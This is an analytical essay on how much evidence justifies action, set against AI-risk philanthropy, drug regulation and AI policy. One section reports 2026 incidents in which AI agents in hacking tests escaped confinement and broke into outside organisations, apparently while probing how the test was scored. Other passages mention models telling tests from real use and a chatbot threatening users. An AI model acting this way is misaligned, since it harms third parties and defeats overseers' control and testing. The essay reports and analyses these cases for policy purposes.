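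Karnofsky distrusted rough estimates in 2011, but he later made AI a priority and helped build a grant-maker that accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The formula allows both positions, although some readers see a contradiction between them. In 2011 he discounted estimates of how much good an action does, whereas in 2021 he defended a probability that an event will happen. Someone can accept that transformative AI is likely this century and still heavily discount a charity's claim to make it safer. His 2021 case was also a form of cluster thinking, since he looked at the burden of proof from several directions and did not rely on any one model.

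His attitude to common sense changed. In 2011 he hesitated to accept arguments whose conclusions went against common sense unless the evidence was strong, and he saw that hesitation as a sign that his prior was working. Ten years later he called dismissing claims simply because they sound wild a dangerous pattern of reasoning. The 2011 formula can't be used to judge whether he was right to change his mind about this, or about metrics and feedback, because its user has to supply the size of the error.

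## How the cost of error sets the standard of evidence

After discounting a claim for weak evidence, a donor or a government still has to decide whether the remaining probability is high enough to act on. A homeowner insures her house against fire, although it will almost certainly never burn down, because the premium is small and a fire would ruin her. She would want far better evidence before demolishing the house to remove the danger.

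### The threshold for action

Suppose that a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a measure costing C would remove a share r of that loss. The measure saves prL on average, so it is worth taking when

p > C / (rL)

With C = 1, r = 0.5 and L = 100, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%. A government that sees a 3% chance that the danger is real should therefore act.

The threshold depends on the relative costs of the two possible mistakes. If the government acts and there is no danger, it wastes 1. If it does nothing and the danger is real, it loses 49, which is the 50 the measure would have saved minus the 1 it would have spent. Odds of 1 to 49, or a probability of 2%, are therefore enough to justify acting. The table keeps r and L fixed and varies the cost of the measure.

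| Cost of the measure | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

People who demand "proof" before acting are applying something like the standard in the bottom row, which makes sense only if the measure costs almost as much as it could save. A large enough L pushes the threshold close to zero, as in Pascal's mugging, and nobody can check whether a stated probability of extinction from AI is really above it.

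A probability also means little until someone compares it with a threshold. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Yet a 15% chance of a loss on that scale would justify almost any measure that worked.

### Acting now or waiting

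Governments can often wait for better evidence. Suppose that over the next year a warning sign would appear with 80% probability if the danger is real and with 10% probability if it isn't. The government starts at 3%. If it acts now, its average gain is

0.03 × 50 − 1 = 0.5

If it waits, there is a 2.4% chance of a true warning (0.03 × 0.8) and a 9.7% chance of a false one (0.97 × 0.1). A warning would raise the probability of danger to 2.4 / 12.1, or about 20%, and a year without one would lower it to 0.7%. The government would then act only after a warning, for an average gain of

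0.024 × 50 − 0.121 × 1 ≈ 1.08

Waiting does more than twice as well, because the government usually ends up not paying for the measure. But this assumes the measure would still work a year later. If the chance of that is q, the gain from waiting falls to 1.08q, and waiting is better only if q is above about 46%.

A government that initially puts the probability of danger at 20% has no reason to wait. Even after a year without a warning, its estimate would be about 5%, which is still above the threshold for acting, so it would act whatever it learned.

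### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to judge when it is strong enough, and that this judgment should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

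Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. In the formula, scientists would supply p, and the government would supply C and L.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists can't leave all such judgements to others, because they have to make some of them long before anyone calculates a probability. In one of her examples, research on the toxic pollutant dioxin, several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one. The reported probability therefore depends on that choice. Jeffrey's advice is still useful for decisions that scientists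 can postpone. When they can't postpone a decision, they can at least publish how the result changes when they classify the doubtful cases differently.

### How medicine varies its standard

Drug regulators have built Hill's idea, that the evidence needed depends on the decision, into formal rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has several routes by which a drug can reach patients:

| Route | What the maker has to show | When it applies |
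|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | Substantial evidence of benefit, traditionally from two well-controlled trials | Most new drugs |
| Accelerated approval | An effect on a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, with further trials to confirm it | Serious illnesses with few good treatments |
| Emergency use | Reason to believe that the product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks | Declared emergencies with no adequate alternative |

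A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck has only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. A product authorized because it "may be effective" could easily be useless, and some have been. The FDA allowed emergency use of hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19 in March 2020 and revoked its permission in June, when the drug seemed unlikely to work. Correction took much longer for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. It received accelerated approval in 2011, and a larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

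The FDA set a much higher standard of evidence for emergency authorization of Covid-19 vaccines. It asked for large trials and a median of two months' follow-up because many millions of healthy people would take them. Unlike a dying patient who tries a drug that fails, a healthy person can lose a great deal.

The 2020 dispute over face masks was about how much evidence to require before recommending a measure to an entire population. In April, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and her colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that the public should wear masks although trials had not shown that this slowed the virus. They thought people had little to lose and possibly a lot to gain, or in other words that C was small and L large. Graham Martin, Esmée Hanna and Robert Dingwall replied that wearing masks might itself cause harm, for example by changing how people behaved. They saw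 masks as the untested measure, and thought Greenhalgh had misused the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it.

Trials later proved possible. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in a random half of about 600 villages, which raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 11% in villages that received surgical masks, while the result for cloth masks was unclear. This supports Greenhalgh's guess that masks would help somewhat. Her argument about cost was strong for voluntary advice but weaker once governments made masks compulsory, because C then included fines and the loss of choice.

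### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The "evidence dilemma" from the forum debate is the choice between acting on thin evidence and acting too late. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) explains how waiting could go wrong: a sudden leap in AI capabilities might make protective measures impossible. In the example of waiting, q would then fall to zero, perhaps without anyone noticing in time.

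Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that companies keep to themselves. They think competition and slow institutions make it worse. The best models improve month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Pre-release tests also predict real behaviour poorly. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often than other models, but scored about as well on standard tests. Outsiders can rarely repeat a company's work because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

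Many people have concluded that governments should wait. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence reaching governments is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about openly offensive statements by AI models than about subtle bias.

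A short record without failures is also weak evidence that a system is safe. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 28% risk of disaster, nine in a row would have succeeded about 5% of the time (0.72⁹), so the record ruled out only very high risks. AI companies have much longer records, but mostly of older models.

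Casper and his co-authors also compare calls for more evidence about AI with past industry campaigns. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had directed research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The tobacco case fits their argument less well than it seems to, because the evidence on smoking was already overwhelming by 1965 and the people who asked for more were ignoring what they had. The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much thinner, so someone can ask for more of it in good faith.

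Money can still influence the argument. Casper and colleagues report that a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy didn't disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. The authors later added a note saying that several had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to check the article's reasoning carefully, but they don't refute it.

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should include simulations, test attacks on AI systems and comparisons with past technologies, as well as observed harm. For example, they say, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also use the histories of tobacco and oil, but say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same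 motives as companies in those industries.

The nuclear example works because physicists could calculate the effect from a well-tested theory, which researchers don't have for AI. Medicine has often given priority to randomised trials, and the California group thinks AI policy must define evidence more broadly because the science of testing AI is immature. That is a good reason to consider weaker evidence, but not to trust it as much as trials. A government using the threshold formula can act on weak evidence while still treating it as weak.

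Health policy reviewers can also use GRADE to rate the strength of each piece of evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) writes that AI policy has plenty of research and a few bodies that review it, but no established process for finding out what researchers agree on. He suggests that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, do this, learning from the UN's climate panel, whose authors argue until they agree or else report their uncertainty in standard terms. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, but he thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this. For now, people with a stake in the outcome supply some of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments sent to US regulators, distinguishes commenters who cite evidence to narrow the choice to their preferred policy from those who cite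 it to widen the range of options.

### Justifying restrictions to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor think that expected value is the wrong test when a government restricts what people may do. They hold that a government should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A donor can bet her own money on a forecast that she can't defend to anyone else, but a government owes people an explanation because its restrictions burden them.

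Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a ban would take something valuable from researchers and small companies because of a danger that many experts doubt. People who want the ban therefore have to provide evidence for it, and show that their estimates of the danger aren't too high. The public is also divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited in the state's report, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

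Unlike the formula, this principle takes into account whether people accept the probability behind a restriction. If L is large enough, the formula can justify any restriction, however few people accept that probability. But people who face a risk from someone else's product have not agreed to it either. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant can reasonably object to an explosion risk that the owner considers negligible, and if the government does nothing, it has sided with the owner. A strict reading of the principle would also let a few reasonable doubters block almost anything. For example, Ronald Fisher's doubts about the harm from smoking could have held up measures against it.

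Narayanan and Kapoor think justification matters less for modest measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, and they do not object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. So in practice they also demand stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. They differ from supporters of the formula mainly over severe restrictions, for which they require a public justification and not just a favourable calculation.

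Caution can also cause deaths. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can often be identified and may sue. If it asks for another trial of a good drug, some patients will die in the meantime, but usually nobody knows which of them the drug would have saved. Regulators therefore hear more about the first mistake than the second. A pause in AI development could do similarly hidden harm by delaying useful medical research, and a complete estimate of C would have to include that harm. The precautionary principle can't decide such cases alone, because a restriction may also carry serious risks.

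### What the incidents of 2026 are evidence for

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' ability to hack when the agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

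These incidents are strong evidence of risks that a sceptic could call hypothetical before July. Present AI agents can break into a real company's computers when nobody has asked them to attack it, and a leading developer can fail to keep them confined or to notice promptly that they have escaped.

They are much weaker evidence about extinction. Suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance. She thinks an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Both numbers are high because careless testing could lead to a breach in either case. The incident is then 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so her estimate should rise from 2% to about 3%. Someone who had thought such a breach nearly impossible with safe technology should change her mind far more. People who agree on every fact about the breach can still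 draw different conclusions from it because they had different expectations beforehand.

In their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI regained control of its agents, so the breach doesn't meet this definition. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That is less alarming than a plan to harm people, but it also means an ordinary goal was enough to lead to an attack on outsiders.

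Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without a breach, so outsiders can't calculate a breach rate from the incidents. The incidents also can't show whether better confinement would solve the problem or whether more capable agents would get around it. A government could still reasonably require companies to secure their tests and report escapes, since the evidence for that danger is direct and the measures are a small burden compared with a ban on development.

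### Policies that produce evidence

A government that thinks a danger is too unlikely to justify an expensive measure may still have good reason to look for warning signs. Suppose that the danger from the earlier example has a probability of only 1%, and that the measure would still be available next year with a probability of 80%. Acting now would lose 0.5 on average. If the government pays for monitoring that detects the warning sign and acts only when it appears, its average gain, before the cost of monitoring, is

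0.8 × (0.008 × 50 − 0.107 × 1) ≈ 0.23

where 0.008 is the chance of a true warning and 0.107 the chance of any warning. If the monitoring costs 0.05, it is worth paying for whenever the danger's probability exceeds about 0.4%, a fifth of the threshold for the measure itself.

Casper and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They separate rules about what developers may do with their AI systems from rules about how developers must go about it, such as keeping records. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring a nutrition label is the second. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing the first kind, but see it as a reason to adopt the second kind sooner.

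Their fifteen proposals include registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI safety institute. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several of the same measures for California. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also calls for policymakers to have leading developers report more.

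Compulsory reporting is also meant to remove the incentive not to look for risks or record them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to describe dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design fault can later help the other side in court. A company that looks for risks and records them may therefore be worse off than one that never looks. If every developer must keep these records and courts can compare them, the careless company loses that advantage.

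Critics of these proposals worry that they would burden developers and lead gradually to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what is proposed. Small developers might find the paperwork harder, which is one reason to require it only for the most expensive models. Casper and colleagues also argue that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. This is slightly too simple, since officials can also misread the information, but it would be odd to defend a policy by keeping the facts about it from the public.

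The evidence also has to be good enough to change a decision. AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In the example, if this cut the chance that a real danger triggers a warning from 80% to 20%, a warning would raise the probability of danger only from 1% to 1.98%, just below the 2% threshold. The monitoring would then be worthless because the government would ignore every warning.

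Some companies and governments try to agree on their response before the evidence arrives. For example, a developer might promise to add safeguards once a model passes a test of hacking ability. People who disagree about when that will happen, or whether it ever will, can still accept the rule. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, and many of the plans include conditions like this, though most such commitments are voluntary.

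Other rules put the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a model is safe before releasing it. Several companies moved in this direction in 2025 by adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The difference between the two kinds of rule matters most when tests are poor. If safeguards are required only after a test detects danger, a dangerous model can be released without them because the test missed the problem. Passing the same test would not be enough under a rule that requires the developer to demonstrate safety.

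## Whether acting on a forecast does any good

A donor can accept that advanced AI might kill everyone and still have no good reason to fund a particular project. The forecast estimates S, the harm to expect if nobody acts, but not r, the share of that harm the project would remove.

### The break-even calculation

At a round figure of $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on nets saves 200,000 people. About 8 billion people are alive today. To save as many of them on average, $1 billion spent against extinction has to lower its probability by

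200,000 / 8 billion = 1 in 40,000

or 0.0025 percentage points. The details change this only slightly. At GiveWell's $3,700 a life for Ituri, the required cut is about 1 in 30,000. If a child saved by a net has 60 years ahead of her and the average person alive has 40, counting years of life instead of lives makes it about 1 in 27,000.

Whether 1 in 40,000 is a lot to ask depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

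| Chance of extinction | Who gave roughly this figure | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI researchers surveyed in 2024 (including disempowerment) | 1 part in 4,000 |
| 3% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the same tournament | 1 part in 150 |
| 0.01% | A firm sceptic | A quarter |
| 0.001% | A firmer one | More than all of it |

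### Why nobody can measure the effect

Extinction would happen to everyone at once, so researchers have no villages to compare.

Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10% and that a $1 billion programme lowers it to 9.9975%. Even researchers who could assign the programme at random to copies of the Earth would need

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.000025² ≈ 1.8 billion

copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only one Earth, they learn almost nothing from the outcome. Humanity's survival is 1.00003 times as likely if the programme worked as if it didn't, so someone who doubted the programme beforehand should doubt it just as much afterwards.

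A forecaster's track record doesn't help either, because no realistic number of forecasts could show that she can tell 10% from 9.9975%.

### The evidence funders use instead

Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that funders have to rely on indirect indicators, whereas environmental charities can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions.

A grantee can at least state how its work is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Take a $10 million project to detect when an AI model is deceiving its developers. A funder might guess that the project has a 10% chance of producing a method that works, that leading companies would then have a 20% chance of adopting it, and that there is a 20% chance that nobody else would have found it in time. She might also guess that the method would prevent one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.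 If the risk is 5%, the project lowers it by

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 50,000

The break-even point for $10 million is 1 in 4 million, so the project looks 80 times as good as nets. But if each of the four guesses about the project is three times too high, their product is 81 times too high and the advantage disappears.

Funders can check some of these steps within a few years, such as whether the method detects deception in present models and whether any company has adopted it. Relying on these checks is like granting a drug accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours, except that no later trial will show whether patients live longer.

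Funders can also ask experts to review a project, but experts judge it by their own views of how AI will develop. According to Campos and Schiff, some people in the field want to use language models until they are good enough to automate safety research. Others think this will fail and want to pause development. If a grant helps a leading company build a safer and more capable model, reviewers from the two camps may agree on what happened but disagree on whether it was good.

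The same disagreement affects audits of past grants. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so raised the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would soon have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. When GiveWell doubted its figures on chlorine dispensers, it could send surveyors to test the water. An auditor of the OpenAI grant would have to know what OpenAI would have done without the money and whether faster progress is harmful. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether the programme had done more good than harm.

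### Charity evaluation for AI safety

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone publishes estimates of what AI safety charities achieve, such as how much $10 million would lower the risk of extinction by 2035. Michael Dickens, who builds such models, answered that AI safety had no GiveWell, and that nobody could make these estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He thought someone could make very rough estimates, but that readers would disagree widely about the inputs, and that different inputs would give radically different results. He still thought people should try more often. The only earlier effort he knew of was a set of models Nuño Sempere built in 2021.

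Even inputs that someone could look up can be wrong. One example Dickens gave was his own model of a test of how AI systems treat animals. Another commenter replied that the test had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed.

Several people offered reasons for the gap. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, pointed out that a line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and that a group working with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. She thought one of the studies GiveWell relies on, by contrast, had taken eight years from start to publication. A commenter from Manifund, which funds projects in the field, added that AI safety is a small community where people are reluctant to criticise one another in public. The largest funders also have little to gain from publishing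 their analyses. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, uses cost-effectiveness estimates to advise people who give more than $100,000 a year, which gives the public nothing to check.

By April 2026, Manifund had published a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTubers and had no more such analyses planned.

Giving What We Can assesses organisations that recommend charities or make grants. It has recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI and other catastrophic risks. In its report on the fund, Giving What We Can listed conflicts of interest, limited access to information and its own lack of expertise, and said it knew of no clearly better option for reducing such risks. Yet it withheld a full recommendation from a global health fund run by the charity Founders Pledge, because errors and poorly justified inputs meant the fund had not shown that its grants were ten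 times as good as giving cash.

The health fund fell short of a standard that nobody could have applied to the AI fund. One donor had assumed from how Giving What We Can presented its recommendations that the two kinds of fund had passed similar tests. The researcher who wrote the reports replied that the aim is to find the best option for donors with a given outlook, even if it isn't the most thoroughly checked. This approach is reasonable for donors who have already decided to give to AI safety, but it can't help those choosing between AI safety and nets, because Giving What We Can compares each fund only with others in the same field.

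### How safety work can backfire

A charity that works on AI could not only waste its donors' money but also make a catastrophe more likely. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on this danger, includes several from Karnofsky. Research on making AI models obey their developers might draw people away from a better approach, give them a false sense of security, or help a small group use AI to seize power. Safety researchers can also do harm by how they work, since annoying an influential official may turn that official against the cause.

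Another writer quoted there argues that solving well-understood safety problems may be harmful. Companies and governments are likely to hold back a model while they can see such a problem in it. If researchers solve the problem, the company releases the model sooner, which leaves less time to work on problems that decision-makers haven't noticed.

A measure against one danger can also increase another. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies would make it easier to regulate but would concentrate power. Suppose this policy halves the risk of losing control of AI and adds two percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% would expect the policy to reduce it by 25 points, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect a reduction of only 0.05 points for the same increase in the risk of tyranny. The interviewer Rob Wiblin says in *Quotes* that well-informed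 people's estimates span this whole range.

The break-even calculation shows how sure a donor needs to be that a project helps. If $1 billion will either lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount, the average effect reaches 1 in 40,000 only if the chance of the good outcome is at least 62.5%:

(0.625 − 0.375) / 10,000 = 1 in 40,000

At 55% the programme still lowers the risk on average, but nets do two and a half times as much good.

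*Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh these effects well enough to call a project good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary choice. That seems right for a campaign to concentrate AI development in a few companies, but too pessimistic for a project that helps companies notice when their test agents escape, because it has a clear benefit and fewer ways to go wrong.

Aid projects backfire too. In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described PlayPumps, roundabouts that pumped water as children played on them. Charities spent millions of dollars installing thousands across Africa, and they turned out worse than the hand pumps they replaced. But people could discover this by looking at the villages that had them.

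### Counting future people

The calculation so far counts only people alive today. If humanity survives, vastly more people may live later, so preventing extinction would be worth far more. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are therefore the most important feature of our actions. They assume that bed nets save one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and compare this with several ways to reduce long-term risks. The table gives the expected benefit of $100, in lives, under three estimates of how many people will live in the future.

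| Spending | 10²⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10¹⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Nets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The lowest estimate of the future population corresponds to 10 billion people per century for a million years. The highest, which Greaves and MacAskill prefer, depends on some chance that people or conscious machines will settle space.

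For the remaining asteroids, they multiply a 1 in 150 million chance of an impact this century by a 1% chance that an impact would cause extinction. They assume that a warning would cut this risk by 5%, and that finding the asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that spending $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore cut the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They acknowledge having "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide the AI estimate.

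Among the long-term options, finding the remaining asteroids has the best evidence but ranks last. The option with the weakest evidence ranks first, by a factor of more than three million. The optimiser's curse would produce this pattern, but the ranking could also be correct, because a neglected danger from a new technology may well be larger than one that astronomers have nearly ruled out.

On the cautious estimate for AI, a donor who counts only people alive now would save more lives by buying nets. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, saving an expected 80,000 of 8 billion people, while $1 billion of nets at $4,000 a life saves 250,000. But Greaves and MacAskill meant their cautious estimate as a lower bound. If the risk is 5% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves an expected 4 million people. *Prioritizing x risks may require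 caring about future people* argues that giving AI safety a high priority probably requires some concern for future generations. The two results suggest that whether it does depends mostly on the guess about r, the size of the risk.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that nets could still come out ahead with 10¹⁴ future people if, for example, someone put the risk from AI at 0.001% and assumed that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. They call this combination unreasonable, but accept that the point is contentious. They add that even if no present project beats nets, research might find one that does, or a fund could save its money until one appears. These possibilities make it harder to prove that nothing useful can be done about the far future, but don't identify anything useful to do.

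### How long the difference lasts

Thorstad pointed out that preventing one catastrophe gains little if another soon follows. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this problem by comparing two $1 million grants. One goes to public health and buys 10,000 years of healthy life. The other adds a small amount p to the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

After those thousand years, the benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, so that the grant no longer makes a difference. If such events happen at a rate of λ per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt), and the benefit lasts 1/λ years on average. If people stay on Earth and live 6 billion healthy years of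 life each year, the grant's expected benefit is

p × 6 billion / λ

To get a deliberately low value for p, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work, of which $1 million buys 20,000, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The grant then produces 0.00012 healthy years of life per year. To match the health grant, it must do so for

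10,000 / 0.00012 ≈ 83 million years

If humanity stays on one planet, nullifying events would have to occur less than once every 83 million years, which is a demanding condition. If people settle other stars, the benefit grows as they spread, so nullifying events would only have to occur less than about once every 7,400 years.

The result is just as sensitive to p. Counting only people alive now, the break-even cut for $1 million is 1 in 40 million, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is equivalent to 10⁻⁸, which is 40% of that. Tarsney also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that implies 10⁻⁷, four times the break-even cut. Todd's figure is 5 million times Tarsney's, whereas the forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by only a factor of eight.

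Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the future. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that nullifying events will be rarer than once in a million years. If both are true, the grant does at least 47 million times as much good as the health grant. Multiplying by the one in a million chance that both are true still leaves its expected benefit at least 47 times as large. But most of this benefit comes from a case with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, because the grant also has to be what saves humanity. Tarsney concludes that the argument holds for people who always maximise expected value, but that it may depend on the kind of tiny probability that Pascal's mugger relies on.

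### What trials of nets leave out

Greaves doesn't think that nets escape this uncertainty. Their distant effects are unknown as well, and no trial can run for a hundred years.

Even trivial choices have large and unpredictable effects. In *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) describe a customer deciding whether to push back through a queue for a missing dollar of change. Her decision changes who meets whom and when, and eventually the identity of almost everyone born in later generations. Greaves and MacAskill think she can ignore these effects because she has no reason to expect them to be better or worse if she goes back than if she walks away, so they cancel out in expectation.

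The distant effects of bed nets don't clearly cancel out, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad ones. A child who survives will probably have children, which increases the population, but parents tend to have fewer children when fewer die, which reduces it. Greaves says she doesn't know which effect is larger, or whether a larger population would make war or extinction more likely. GiveWell has added many effects to its model since 2012, including stillbirths and insecticide resistance, but not effects on population over many generations. Greaves expects these population effects to outweigh the sixty or so years of life gained by a child whom a net saves, and feels clueless about whether they are good or bad.

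If she is right, the trials settle only the near-term part of the case for nets. In the break-even calculation, $1 billion of nets saves 200,000 lives. For a donor who counts only people alive now, nets would have to raise the extinction risk by 1 in 40,000 to cancel that benefit, and it is hard to see how they could. For a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future people, a rise of 1 in 500 million is enough, and nobody can rule that out. Cluelessness is therefore a serious problem mainly for donors who already give great weight to the far future.

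Even for those donors, it doesn't make the two causes equal. Both have unknown distant effects, but nets have a well-supported near-term benefit, while AI safety work has little near-term benefit apart from its possible effect on a catastrophe in the next few decades. If the donor ignores everything she can't estimate, nets are the better choice. AI safety is the better choice only if she has positive reasons to think that it improves the future. Greaves and MacAskill think she does, because the work aims directly at the far future. They consider it too pessimistic to say that the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. The examples of backfire make that less obvious, though they don't show that harm is as likely as success.

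A harder objection concerns considerations nobody has thought of yet. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without suspecting how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on what they know, and can include "everything I haven't thought of" as one more possibility. A decision made this way is rational, but it may turn out no better than the medieval one.

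One could also help people nearby without claiming to improve the world as a whole. In an exchange published with *Quotes*, Magnus Vinding argues that we should help a stranger in torment even if we can't say whether doing so reduces suffering overall. The reply was that most people chose their charities to do good on balance, so it is suspiciously convenient if they lose that reason but still support the same charities. This counts against donors who support bed nets only because they think nets are the best use of money for the world, but has less force against someone who simply wants fewer children to die of malaria.

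### Ways of giving under this uncertainty

Some funders accept that most of their grants will fail and hope that a few will succeed enormously, an approach Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving. A common example is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which helped to start the Green Revolution and greatly increased harvests. If a funder makes a hundred grants of $10 million each to reduce the risk of human extinction, and only one of them works, cutting the risk by 1 in 40,000, the hundred grants together save about as many lives per dollar, in expectation, as malaria nets.

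However, hits-based funders need to be able to tell which grants were hits. Farmers could see that the new wheat yielded more, but a grant that prevents an extinction looks the same afterwards as one that did nothing. Even where hits are visible, a poor funder can use the method to excuse its failures for a long time. If each grant has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that a hundred in a row will all fail, so a hundred failures are only weak evidence that the true chance is lower.

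Another approach is to divide the money between worldviews, or sets of basic assumptions about ethics and evidence. A foundation might reserve part of its budget for people alive today and part for the long-term future, and look for the best projects within each. Neel Nanda proposed something similar in the discussion that Trazzi started, suggesting that evaluators estimate what an extra million dollars would do under each of several stated worldviews. Dividing the budget prevents a foundation from spending all of it on the basis of one speculative calculation, but it also means that part of the money always goes to something that looks much worse from the other worldview. The division is also hard to justify, because it depends on how the foundation counts worldviews. A foundation that lists one worldview favouring nets and three favouring AI safety will split its budget differently from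 one that treats those three as variants of the same view.

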